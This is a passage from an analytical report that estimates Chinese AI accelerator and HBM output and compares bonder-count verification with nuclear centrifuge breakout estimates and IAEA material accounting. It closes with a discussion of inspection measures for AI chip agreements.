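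SemiAnalysis's estimate of 910C output in 2025 is more than twice Bloomberg's, and this gap is harder to explain. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* relays Bloomberg's report, in which people familiar with Huawei's plans expected about 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend line. The upper figure for dies is about 10 percent above SemiAnalysis's total for 2025, which is 805,000 chips containing 1.46 million dies. Neither account gives enough detail to show which is right about the 910C in 2025.

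Epoch AI's range for Huawei is much narrower than these disagreements. Epoch AI measures output in H100-equivalents, units of computing power equal to one Nvidia H100. It estimates 530,000 for 2025, with a 90 percent range of 450,000 to 620,000, which is a band factor of 1.17. The example's band factor is 1.69, even though its inspector can enter the plant and count the bonders. The range is narrow because Epoch AI accepts most of one analyst's account. If the Commerce Department's figure covers all Ascends, the true number is far outside that range.

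### Chinese memory in 2026

Forecasts of Huawei's 2026 accelerator output depend heavily on how much memory the company can get. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that China had enough logic capacity for more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, but they expected CXMT to produce only about 2 million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of those chips. A forecast based only on logic capacity would therefore have been more than 16 times as high.

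Epoch AI's later estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascends, about five times as many as Patel and colleagues thought domestic memory could support. The difference comes almost entirely from other sources of memory:

| Model | Memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory instead of HBM | 750,000 |
| 910C | HBM stockpiled by 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
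| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

A count of China's HBM bonders could be used to estimate only the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM. Half of the total has no HBM, and the remaining chips use HBM stacked by foreign companies. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative because it infers the quantity from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung's memory.

SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI give similar estimates of how many chips domestic HBM could support, 250,000 and 240,000, because SemiAnalysis assumes more stacks in total but also more per chip. SemiAnalysis counts 910Cs, which need eight stacks each, so its chips would contain 2 million stacks. Epoch AI models a version of the 950DT that needs four, so its chips would contain 960,000. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets three-quarters of CXMT's stacks and all of XMC's, and that XMC makes a tenth as many as CXMT.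 Total Chinese output would then be about 1.2 million stacks, or 1.6 million if a fifth of the packages failed.

The number of stacks depends heavily on when production grows during the year. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate that CXMT was using about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and will use nearly 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. Multiplying the later rate by twelve gives 360,000 wafers. If the monthly rate rises steadily instead, CXMT would start only 210,000 wafers during the year.

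Many of those wafers would not become finished chips until 2027. Epoch AI allows five months from starting a memory wafer to finishing an accelerator, so accelerators finished in 2026 use wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026. If CXMT started no more than 5,000 wafers a month in late 2025, the total for that twelve-month period is 86,000 to 111,000, less than a third of 360,000. In Epoch AI's full model, the two timing adjustments cut the number of Ascends with domestic HBM by a factor of four.

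The next table shows how much estimates of China's HBM output in 2026 could differ. The rows without timing adjustments multiply the first row by four, and the last row also doubles the number of wafers.

| Basis of the estimate | HBM stacks in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's model | 1.2 to 1.6 million |
| Patel and colleagues, CXMT only | About 2 million |
| Epoch AI's model without timing adjustments | 5 to 6 million |
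| The same, with 60,000 wafers a month at CXMT | 10 to 12 million |

The figure of 60,000 wafers comes from Borecraft's *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026), a blog post relaying reports that CXMT was shifting about 20 percent of its output toward HBM3. Wang and colleagues put the share at less than 9 percent at the end of 2026. Their estimate has better support because they checked it against the filings for CXMT's stock market listing, which show that about 99 percent of its 2025 revenue came from ordinary memory. The filings don't rule out a larger shift in 2026, though, especially if the government pushes CXMT to make more HBM.

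Yield is another possible source of error. Wang and colleagues model CXMT's 8-high HBM3 with a yield of 35 percent for the DRAM dies and 70 percent for stacking and packaging them, or about 25 percent overall. This is within the 20 to 30 percent that Reuters reported for CXMT's HBM3E. If Reuters' figure also includes dies lost before stacking, it is the wrong yield to use with a count of bonders. At a stack yield of 70 percent, the invented state's bonders could support about 850,000 accelerators a year, compared with 300,000 at 25 percent. The true number for 12-high stacks would probably be lower, since taller stacks are harder for CXMT to make.

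### Two estimates of China's computing power

Agreement between different methods can also be misleading. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips that China has bought, smuggled and made, along with those its companies rent abroad, for a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents (90 percent range: 1.8 to 4.8 million). Another ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much computing power Chinese companies need to train and run their AI models, also came to 2.8 million.

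The first article presents the match between the two totals as a sign that both are on the right track, since the two authors worked separately. But the second estimate divides a minimum of about 558,000 H100-equivalents by an assumed utilization of 20 percent for the whole stock of chips, which gives about 2.8 million. At 10 percent, the total would be 5.6 million, and at 40 percent it would be 1.4 million. The second author chose 20 percent partly because it was in the range others commonly proposed. The match is therefore weak evidence that either total is right.

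The first article's range is also less precise than it appears. Its band factor is 1.63, but the author is confident only that the total is correct to within an order of magnitude. One input, an estimate by the think tank CNAS of the chips smuggled into China in 2024, ranges from 17,500 to 780,000. The author's median estimate of smuggling in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after news of a single alleged smuggling scheme.

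### The memory gap of late 2024

In one case, a gap between estimated sales and use coincided with a real stockpile. Epoch AI estimates that memory makers sold $7.5 billion of HBM in the last quarter of 2024. The four designers in its model used all but about $2.65 billion of it, leaving roughly 36 percent unexplained. On December 2, the United States announced limits on HBM exports to China, with full compliance required by December 31. The unexplained share fell to 15 percent in the following quarter.

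Epoch AI assumes that most of the 7 million stacks Samsung shipped to China in December held 16 gigabytes and cost $12 to $15 per gigabyte, which would make them worth $1.3 to $1.7 billion. Subtracting them would leave 13 to 17 percent of the quarter's supply unexplained, about the same as in the next quarter.

The fit is good, but it depends on the assumed capacity of each stack. Epoch AI chose 16 gigabytes because Huawei's 910B used stacks of that size. If the stacks had held 24 gigabytes each, the shipments would have been worth $2.0 to $2.5 billion, which is nearly the whole gap.

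The gap in the last quarter was also not unusual for 2024, when Epoch AI estimates that about a third of HBM supply was unexplained in every quarter. The unexplained amount in dollars rose sharply at the end of the year, but mostly because the market grew from $4.9 billion to $7.5 billion. The later fall in the unexplained share to 15 percent is stronger evidence that Chinese buying mattered.

Error in the model could also explain part of the gap. Because the gap is the difference between two large estimates, a small error in either can change it a lot. If the true supply had been 10 percent lower, the gap would have shrunk from $2.65 billion to $1.9 billion, or by 28 percent.

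Epoch AI already knew about the stockpiling from the reports when it interpreted the gap, so it had a cause, a date and an approximate number of stacks to compare with the unexplained memory. The case therefore shows that a component model can support evidence from other sources, but it does not show that an analyst could have discovered the stockpile from the model alone. A smaller stockpile would have been even harder to notice. Memory for 100,000 accelerators, with eight 16-gigabyte stacks each, would have been worth only $150 to $190 million, or 2 to 3 percent of that quarter's supply.

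## Centrifuge counts and breakout estimates as a precedent

Nuclear analysts have long used counts of gas centrifuges to estimate how much enriched uranium a country could produce. The best-documented case is Iran. As with bonders, the calculation multiplies the number of machines by the output of each and by the time they run. Inspectors in Iran could also weigh the uranium, so the Iranian estimates help show how well machine counts work when the supporting data are good.

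### Separative work

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors typically need about 4 percent, and weapons-grade uranium usually has 90 percent. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so that the slightly heavier uranium-238 moves outward. One machine separates very little, so operators connect many in a cascade.

A cascade divides its feed into a product, which is richer in uranium-235, and leftover "tails", which are poorer. Analysts measure the effort this takes in separative work units (SWU) and rate each centrifuge by the units it can supply in a year. As Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* explains, a machine with a higher rating can enrich more uranium in less time. The work needed is:

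SWU = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f)

P, T and F are the kilograms of uranium in the product, tails and feed, and p, t and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. V is a value function:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

The function is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture becomes purer in either direction. The amounts of feed and tails follow from conservation of mass, since both the total uranium and the uranium-235 that enter the plant must either leave it or remain inside.

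The calculation also needs a target amount of material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants, uses the "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out that a bomb could be made. This is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium and 8 kilograms for plutonium. Both values allow for losses in manufacturing.

At 90 percent enrichment, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 come in 27.8 kilograms of uranium. If the plant leaves 0.4 percent uranium-235 in its tails, it needs about 8,000 kilograms of natural uranium and produces 7,975 kilograms of tails. The work is:

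49 (product) + 43,650 (tails) − 38,965 (feed) = about 4,700 SWU

With tails of 0.3 percent, the plant would need only 6,100 kilograms of natural uranium, but the work would rise to about 5,400 units. A state with plenty of uranium and few centrifuges would therefore accept richer tails. *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* (Heinonen 2015) gives a figure of about 5,000 units for one significant quantity, which is between these two results.

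### Breakout time for 5,060 centrifuges

Breakout time is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon. It does not include the time needed to make the weapon. The IAEA estimates that turning highly enriched uranium compounds into metal components would alone take one to three weeks, assuming the state has already built and tested everything it needs to do so.

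The 2015 nuclear agreement let Iran enrich uranium with 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, its first-generation model. If each supplies 0.9 units a year, the breakout time from natural uranium is:

5,060 × 0.9 = 4,554 SWU a year

4,734 ÷ 4,554 = 1.04 years, or about 12.5 months

The number of centrifuges corresponds to the number of bonders in the memory estimate, and the enrichment work needed for one significant quantity corresponds to the number of memory dies per accelerator.

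Uranium that Iran had already enriched would shorten the time considerably, because most of the work goes into the early stages. FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) borrows the phrase "stored enrichment work" for low-enriched uranium and estimates that one significant quantity requires roughly 1,000 kilograms of it. The formula gives almost the same figure if the plant starts at 3.5 percent and leaves tails of 1 percent. The table assumes richer tails for richer feeds, since an operator in a hurry would set the tails aside for later use.

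| Starting enrichment | Tails | Uranium needed | Work needed | Time with 5,060 IR-1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 0.4% | 8,000 kg | 4,700 SWU | 12.5 months |
| 3.5% | 1% | 990 kg | 1,330 SWU | 3.5 months |
| 20% | 3.5% | 146 kg | 290 SWU | 23 days |
| 60% | 20% | 49 kg | 62 SWU | 5 days |

The agreement therefore limited Iran's uranium as well as its centrifuges. According to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, Iran could keep at most 300 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 3.5 percent. About two-thirds of the gas by weight is uranium, so the limit allowed enough for a fifth of a significant quantity. Starting with that stock would cut the breakout time in the example from 12.5 to about 10.6 months. A stock five times as large, with no extra centrifuges, would cut it to 3.5 months.

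### Why estimates for Iran differed

Analysts disagreed relatively little about the output of an IR-1. The AEI Critical Threats Project (2012) used 0.9 units a year, which it described as roughly what the machines had demonstrated. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* calculated that 126,500 IR-1s would supply 100,000 units a year, or 0.79 each. The higher figure is 14 percent above the lower one.

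Even so, two estimates with different inputs could agree by coincidence. The Wisconsin Project also gives one year as the breakout time for 5,060 centrifuges, but it assumes slower machines than the calculation above. It also assumes less work per bomb, about 4,000 units instead of 4,700, because it equates 100,000 units with about 25 bombs. These two differences almost cancel out. An analyst who compared only the final answers would think the two calculations confirmed each other's inputs.

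Breakout estimates differed partly because they defined a bomb's worth of uranium differently. *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, uses 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, which contains 22.5 kilograms of uranium-235 at 90 percent enrichment. The IAEA also uses 25 kilograms, but counts only the uranium-235. Using the Institute's smaller amount reduces the enrichment work, and so the breakout time, by a tenth.

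Centrifuge counts depended on which machines an analyst included. The agreement allowed 6,104 installed IR-1s but only 5,060 enriching uranium. The Wisconsin Project gives breakout times of 10 months for the first number and a year for the second. Before the agreement, the AEI Critical Threats Project counted the 6,208 centrifuges that Iran was feeding with uranium in November 2011 and left out others that were installed but not yet enriching. An inspector counting bonders similarly has to decide whether to include machines that a plant has installed but not qualified.

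Broken machines and other delays lengthen breakout time, but not all analysts tried to predict them. The Institute for Science and International Security allowed for breakage and some inefficiency, but not for every kind of problem that had troubled Iran's program. It described its result as a realistic minimum and avoided a best estimate because the uncertainties were too large. A government would use the minimum to decide how much warning it needs, but would want a best estimate to predict what Iran would manage. The two figures can differ without either being wrong, just as a bonding plant's maximum output can be far above its likely output.

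Reconfiguring the cascades is another source of delay. A cascade designed for reactor fuel does not produce 90 percent enriched uranium efficiently, so the operator has to change the piping or pass the material through in several steps. If this took two weeks, it would add about 4 percent to a 12.5-month estimate but almost quadruple a 5-day one. Such delays matter most when the starting stock is already highly enriched, because the enrichment itself takes less time.

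The starting stock caused the largest differences between estimates. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* estimates that 6,104 IR-1s would need at least 2.3 months to produce the fuel for one bomb, using stored low-enriched uranium first, and at least 3.5 years for five bombs. The last four bombs would therefore take nearly 40 months, or about 10 months each. That matches the organization's 10-month estimate for the same number of machines, so the stock explains nearly all of the difference between 2.3 and 10 months.

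Starting with more highly enriched uranium shortened the estimates further. International Business Times UK's *Iran can Make Uranium for Nuclear Bomb in Just One Month* reports an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security that breakout would take at least 1.0 to 1.6 months if Iran used all of its uranium enriched to nearly 20 percent. The Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* gives a breakout time of two or three months before the 2015 agreement and more than a year under it. These figures are for different uranium stocks and numbers of centrifuges, so the range from one month to over a year is little evidence of how accurately analysts could estimate a centrifuge's output.

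### When inspectors lost access

The United States left the agreement in 2018, after which Iran installed more centrifuges and enriched uranium to higher levels. From 2021, inspectors could no longer track how many centrifuges Iran was making, but they could still count those installed at declared plants, so estimates of declared capacity continued. The Cipher Brief's *Analysis of Sept 2022 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2022) put that capacity at about 16,600 separative work units a year, up from 12,600 in the previous reporting period. This was enough to produce about three and a half significant quantities a year from natural uranium.

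Without production records, inspectors could not compare the number of centrifuges Iran had made with the number it had installed. Spare machines could have been in a warehouse or at a secret plant, so an estimate for the declared plants might be accurate but leave out the machines that mattered most.

The missing machines became more important as Iran's uranium became more enriched. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* notes that enrichment to 60 percent accomplishes over 90 percent of the work needed to reach weapons grade, so secret sites can be smaller. In a blog post for The Times of Israel, Goldston estimates that one cascade of 175 IR-6 centrifuges could turn 60 percent uranium into enough weapons-grade material for a bomb every 25 days. By the formula above, each machine would produce about 5.2 units a year, nearly six times the output of an IR-1. Starting from natural uranium,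 the same cascade would need more than five years to produce enough for a bomb.

After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the inspectors lost track of the uranium too. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the IAEA still could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and 8,599.6 kilograms of lower-enriched uranium. It had lost what it calls continuity of knowledge more than a year earlier, so it could no longer trace the material from one inspection to the next.

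Published estimates of how many bombs the 60 percent stock could supply are still close to each other. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said as many as 10, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, and Goldston gives nine. Dividing the stock's uranium-235 by 25 kilograms gives 10.6, while allowing for losses to 20 percent tails gives nine. Both estimates describe the stock before the strikes and do not show how much of it survived or how many working centrifuges Iran could use to enrich it.

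The inspectors' count left out one plant. Weiss (2026) reports in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access* that Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. The agency has not inspected the plant, and its exact location remains unconfirmed. By late 2026, Grossi saw no sign that Iran was repairing or rebuilding its damaged plants, but that observation gave little information about centrifuges that might never have been in those plants.

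Analysts can therefore still calculate how fast a given number of centrifuges would enrich a given stock, but they have no verified value for either. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026) reports that, without access, the IAEA could not conclude that Iran had kept all its declared material in peaceful use. This is not a finding that Iran diverted material. Any breakout time published under these conditions rests on assumed values, however precise the number looks.

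### Measurement error at plutonium plants

Inspectors can face a similar problem at a plant they visit regularly. A reprocessing plant dissolves used reactor fuel and extracts plutonium, which can be used directly in a weapon. If the plant separates 8 tonnes a year and the measurements are uncertain by 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

The IAEA checks such plants by closing a material balance:

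material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

For plutonium in solutions and powders, this number is rarely zero, even if nobody has taken anything, because some material sticks to pipes, some goes into waste, and every measurement has an error. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1 percent for plutonium reprocessing, 0.2 percent for uranium enrichment, and 25 percent for waste in separate storage.

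An inspector has to decide how large a shortfall should trigger an alarm. Advisers to the IAEA recommended a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting a diversion of one significant quantity, with false alarms less than 5 percent of the time. Those two requirements lead to a formula for the smallest loss an inspector could expect to detect:

E = 3.29 × relative measurement uncertainty × plutonium throughput

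The number 3.29 is twice 1.645. An alarm threshold set 1.645 standard deviations above zero would trigger a false alarm 5 percent of the time when nothing is missing. The true loss has to be 1.645 standard deviations above that threshold for inspectors to detect it 95 percent of the time.

Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, reports a 1990 calculation by Marvin Miller of MIT for Japan's Rokkasho plant. With a 1 percent uncertainty and one inventory a year, E was 246 kilograms, more than 30 significant quantities. At that setting, a diversion of 8 kilograms would trigger the alarm only about 6 percent of the time, barely more often than it would with no diversion.

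More frequent inventories would help in principle. If inspectors closed the balance every week, the throughput in each period would be one fifty-second as large, and E would fall to about 5 kilograms before allowing for errors in measuring material inside the plant. But *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) points out that a physical inventory of a large plant takes about a week. Inspectors would therefore have to measure the material while it was still in the equipment, which is less accurate. A state could also take about 150 grams a week and have a significant quantity after a year, without a large loss in any one week.

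The IAEA responded to the problem by adopting a more modest goal based on what its instruments could achieve. Lyman reports that the agency later dropped that goal but left its detection targets for one significant quantity unchanged. Kuperman and colleagues argue that the agency had lowered the standard to match its methods. Cameras and seals can provide some of the missing assurance, though Kuperman and colleagues note that inspectors cannot cover every pipe, valve and tank.

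Several real discrepancies took years to resolve:

- At a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, about 69 kilograms of plutonium was unaccounted for by 1994. The operator believed it was stuck in the equipment, but its measurements there were uncertain by about 15 percent, or 10 kilograms, which is more than a significant quantity. It spent $100 million on cleaning out and replacing equipment to reduce the discrepancy to less than 10 kilograms.
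- At Tokai's reprocessing plant, the gap between the plutonium that should have arrived and the plutonium the operator measured had reached 206 kilograms by 2003. Japan soon reduced this to 59 kilograms by attributing the rest to waste and radioactive decay. Lyman found it unclear how the operator could know those amounts so precisely.
- At Britain's Thorp plant, a pipe leaked solution containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium. The growing loss attracted no notice for eight months, although the operator and European inspectors had described its accounting as close to real-time.

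These discrepancies show how much can be missing from the accounts of a plant with professional operators and regular inspections, though none is evidence of diversion. The IAEA's uncertainty is a fixed share of throughput, so it is larger at larger plants, but the amount of plutonium in a bomb stays the same. Estimates of accelerator output have the same weakness, because a given percentage error represents more accelerators as output grows.

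### Centrifuges and bonders compared

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, sees a similarity between the two fields in the need to track a whole country's stock of items with both civilian and military uses. Baker concentrates on inspecting chips. For a count of the tools that make them, the comparison is less favorable:

| | Uranium enrichment | AI accelerators |
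|---|---|---|
| Machine to count | Centrifuge | Thermocompression bonder |
| Unit of output | Separative work unit | Die bonded |
| Amount needed | About 4,700 SWU for 25 kg of uranium-235 | 96 bonds for eight 12-high stacks |
| Evidence for output per machine | Uranium that inspectors weighed | World sales and old product data |
| Other uses of the machine | Few | Packaging processors and other chips |
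| Stored work | Low-enriched uranium | Finished HBM stacks |
| Agreed quantity | 25 kg of uranium-235 or 8 kg of plutonium | None |

The nuclear method's clearest advantage is its evidence for output per machine. Inspectors knew how much enriched uranium Iran's declared plants had produced, so analysts could divide that output by the number of centrifuges. The results differed by about 14 percent. In the comparison with world HBM sales, the highest figure for output per bonder was almost four times the lowest. Inspectors could narrow that range if a state let them measure the output of one working plant.

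Conservation of material also helps nuclear inspectors more than it helps anyone tracking chips. A plant cannot create uranium-235, so the amounts in the product and tails have to add up to the amount in the feed. If they do not, the inspector knows that a measurement is wrong or that material is missing. Dies have to end up somewhere too, but an operator can claim that missing ones were defective. Detectors at a doorway can also sense the radiation from uranium and plutonium, while accelerators give off no comparable signal.

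One advantage of accelerators is that inspectors can count them. The IAEA expects some discrepancy at plants that handle loose material, but none at places that hold only separate items. Finished accelerators and memory stacks are separate items. If inspectors could see all of them, the error in their count could be far below the 1 percent expected at a plutonium plant.

A bonder's purpose is also harder to infer than a centrifuge's. A centrifuge plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material but has little use outside enrichment, so a secret one is strong evidence of a violation. A bonder might be packaging ordinary processors, as hundreds of Intel's have done. Even if it is stacking memory for accelerators, those accelerators may be for civilian use. Inspectors at an enrichment plant can measure how close the uranium is to weapons grade, but an accelerator for a military project can be identical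 to one for a commercial data center.

Accelerators also change much faster than enriched uranium does as a product. The IAEA's significant quantities for uranium have stayed the same since its first safeguards glossary in 1980, while the number of memory dies in an Nvidia accelerator rose by half between the B200 and the B300.

The significant quantity is useful even though experts dispute its size. NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites an estimate by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, that a technically advanced state would need only 3 kilograms of plutonium for a 20-kiloton bomb. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for its own purposes. He argues that halving the IAEA's value would require inspections about twice as often and be politically difficult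 because of the cost. The value is partly a compromise, but inspectors can use it to determine which losses they have to be able to detect. No treaty sets a comparable threshold for accelerators, so there is no agreed way to decide whether an error of 50,000 is tolerable.

A breakout estimate starts from a stock that inspectors have recently verified and covers only the next few weeks or months, so it does not accumulate years of error as a stockpile estimate does. Breakout estimates for Iran lost this advantage after June 2025 because analysts no longer had a recent count to start from.

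Neither method can find a hidden plant by counting machines at declared ones. Baker reports that early nuclear inspections, which focused on declared sites, repeatedly failed to detect secret facilities. The stronger system that followed has had no known major failure, but it also draws on tips from national intelligence agencies. A hidden plant could be small in either field. Goldston's cascade has 175 centrifuges, and the invented state has 100 bonders. Both would need supplies from elsewhere. The cascade could produce a bomb's worth of uranium in 25 days only if it started with uranium already enriched to 60 percent, and the bonders could make nothing without DRAM dies.

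## Inspection measures that narrow the estimate

Inspectors with enough access to a bonding plant could replace most of the assumptions in the accelerator estimate with measurements, as inspectors in Iran did by weighing enriched uranium. In the invented example, these measurements could reduce the band factor from 1.69 to about 1.04, though no one has publicly shown such precision in a packaging plant.

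### Counting bonders and bonds

Inspectors could start with a list of every bonder's serial number, location and number of bond heads. In the chip agreement that Baker outlines, states would declare both AI chips and the machines that make them. He argues that detailed declarations help even when they are false, because they are easier to disprove. If a state declared only a national total of 100 bonders, inspectors might have to visit every plant to check it. If it declared 40 at one plant, an inspector who found 43 there would know the declaration was wrong.

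An operator could put the same serial number on two machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that basic serial numbers on chips would not be secure against an adversary, and the same is presumably true of serial numbers on bonders. Inspectors could add tamper-evident seals and check the building against its floor plans for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. These measures would not find uninventoried tools at other sites.

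Inspectors could measure throughput by timing the bonders at work. If the machines' speeds have a standard deviation of 10 percent, timing ten of the 100, chosen at random, would give the average to within about 5 percent, enough to reduce the example's band factor to 1.40. But a state that wanted to hide output could slow its machines during the visit. Unannounced visits would make this harder, though a timed run would still show only that a bonder can work at least that fast.

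A counter on each machine would be better, because a count of bonds replaces both throughput and productive hours in the equation. The count would include bonds made on an added night shift. Baker suggests putting instruments on chip-making machines, or on their power supplies, to monitor production. A power meter might work well for film bonding, because the machine heats and cools for every die. Tacking takes less heat, so those bonds might be harder to detect.

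Some bonds never become part of a product. In the earlier breakdown of a bonder's year, the machine spent 350 hours on experiments and 6,132 on production. If it bonded at the same rate in both, its counter would overstate production by almost 6 percent. Inspectors would need the tool's log to separate experimental bonds from production bonds, and would have to check that "experimental" stacks did not end up in accelerators.

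### Yield, product mix and supplies

Inspectors could measure yield by choosing stacks and packages at random and watching the operator test them. If failures were independent, testing about 550 of each would estimate the example's combined yield to within 3 percent. But failures come in batches and yields change as staff learn, so inspectors would have to spread the sample across all the machines and the whole year. They would also need to include some stacks they already knew to be good, in case the operator had set the tester to reject good ones. Scrap records, backed by the supervised destruction described earlier, would show whether the plant's total losses matched the sample.

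Inspectors could also sample packages to learn the product mix. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests examining a sample of chips, possibly partway through production, to check that they contain any control features the agreement requires. Inspectors could count the stacks and memory dies in the same samples. If one package in ten had 8-high stacks instead of 12-high ones, 29 random samples would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. Overlooking those packages would make the output estimate about 3 percent too low. Once inspectors found a second product, they would need more samples, or reliable batch records, to work out its share.

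Inspectors can also check the estimate against purchases of supplies. Every stack needs one base die, so the invented state would use 10.2 million a year. If it bonded with film and each die measured 11 by 11 millimeters, it would also need at least 14,800 square meters of film. Film purchases are a less precise check because some film goes to waste in offcuts and on dies that fail before bonding.

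Scher and Thiergart doubt that raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. Their objection is fair for solder or molding compound, but not for base dies, which go only into HBM.

Purchase records can also expose a false explanation. Baker describes how, between 2002 and 2006, Syria's atomic energy agency bought large amounts of barite, a mineral that can shield against radiation. Syria said the barite was for hospital treatment rooms, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. The IAEA noted the discrepancy in a report that concluded Syria had very likely tried to build a secret reactor.

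### What published proposals ask for

Several proposals for AI agreements include some of these measures, but none includes an estimate of how accurately inspectors could measure a plant's output. Article VI of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues covers production from HBM to final assembly, but leaves the monitoring methods to an annex not yet written. The article would halt AI chip production at any plant that inspectors could not track, which would give operators a strong reason to accept instruments on their machines. It would also let the treaty's governing council limit annual production of AI chips. To enforce such a limit, inspectors would need to know how far off their output figures could be.

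Scher and Thiergart propose a register of production facilities, records of every transfer of components, and plant inspections with cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits. Inspectors would check that each plant has the manufacturing capacity it claims. Scher and Thiergart rate these inspections as highly feasible and think they could be ready in less than a year, but leave many details of production tracking to future work.

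Wasil and colleagues would use a fab's floor area or its number of lithography machines to estimate the maximum number of chips it could have made. A bonder count uses the same kind of reasoning, but they give no margin of error for their method. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists inspections as a way to enforce a maximum number of chips, also without a margin of error. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that production monitoring is feasible because so few companies package advanced chips. Having few companies would reduce the number of plants to visit, but would not make the measurements at each plant more accurate.

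Baker comes closest to discussing accuracy. He aims to detect "very large numbers" of hidden chips, and he notes that inspectors must allow a smaller error at each step than they would accept overall, because the errors add up. He does not put numbers on either.

### The example after inspection

Suppose inspectors know the invented state's tool count to within a factor of 1.01, its logged bonds to within 1.02 and its combined yield to within 1.03, and have established the product mix exactly. These factors are assumptions. Combining them by the same rule as before gives:

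ln K = √(0.00010 + 0.00039 + 0.00087) = 0.037

K = e^0.037 = 1.04

The 90 percent band is then 1.04 to 1.12 million accelerators a year. The table adds the measurements one at a time.

| Measurements available | Band factor | 90% range (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 0.64 to 1.82 |
| Logged bonds | 1.28 | 0.84 to 1.38 |
| Logged bonds, product mix | 1.19 | 0.91 to 1.28 |
| Logged bonds, product mix, yield | 1.11 | 0.97 to 1.19 |
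| All of these and a tool inventory | 1.04 | 1.04 to 1.12 |

Bond counters narrow the estimate the most. A better tool inventory matters only once the other errors are small. If inspectors can log every declared bonder but might have missed a tenth of the machines, they cannot know the total to within 4 percent.

One poor measurement would make the whole estimate less precise. If inspectors knew the yield only to within a factor of 1.10, the combined factor would also be about 1.10, however good the logs were. The original calculation also assumes that the errors are independent. A dishonest operator would try to make them all push the estimate in the same direction, which at worst would give a factor of 1.06.

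To test whether the factor of 1.04 is realistic, inspectors would need a trial at a plant whose operator knew the true output and withheld it until they had made their estimate. They would have to compare the counters with a video count of bonds, for both film bonding and tacking, measure how many logged bonds never became part of a product, and compare the sampled yield with the yield of everything the plant made. If the factor is right, about nine in ten monthly estimates should be within 4 percent of the true output. A year of accurate estimates at one plant would be weak evidence, because the same errors could repeat every month, so the trial should include several plants.

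A trial with an honest operator would also not show how well the measures work against cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls for pilot programs and "red teaming", in which people deliberately try to defeat a system. It covers monitoring how data centers use AI chips, but packaging plants need the same kind of test. For example, the operator could try to hide 5 percent of its output, and the organizers could record how often inspectors noticed.

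### Trade secrets and the reliability of logs

The most useful records are also some of the most sensitive. A bonder's log may contain the temperature, force and timing of each bond, which a competitor could use to copy the process. Sampled packages could reveal an unreleased design. A customer who knew a memory maker's yield could estimate its costs and demand a lower price.

Inspectors do not need most of this information. A sealed counter could report the number of bonds each day without the temperatures and forces. An X-ray could show how many stacks a package contains without anyone opening it. Arms inspectors have worked under similar restrictions. Baker reports that under START I, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, hosts typically escorted the inspectors, supplied some of their equipment and checked the rest.

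Yield is harder to keep confidential. It accounts for nearly two-thirds of the remaining variance in the example, so inspectors need it to estimate output to within a factor of 1.04. They could count good stacks leaving the test area instead of asking for the yield, but anyone with that count and the bond count could calculate the yield.

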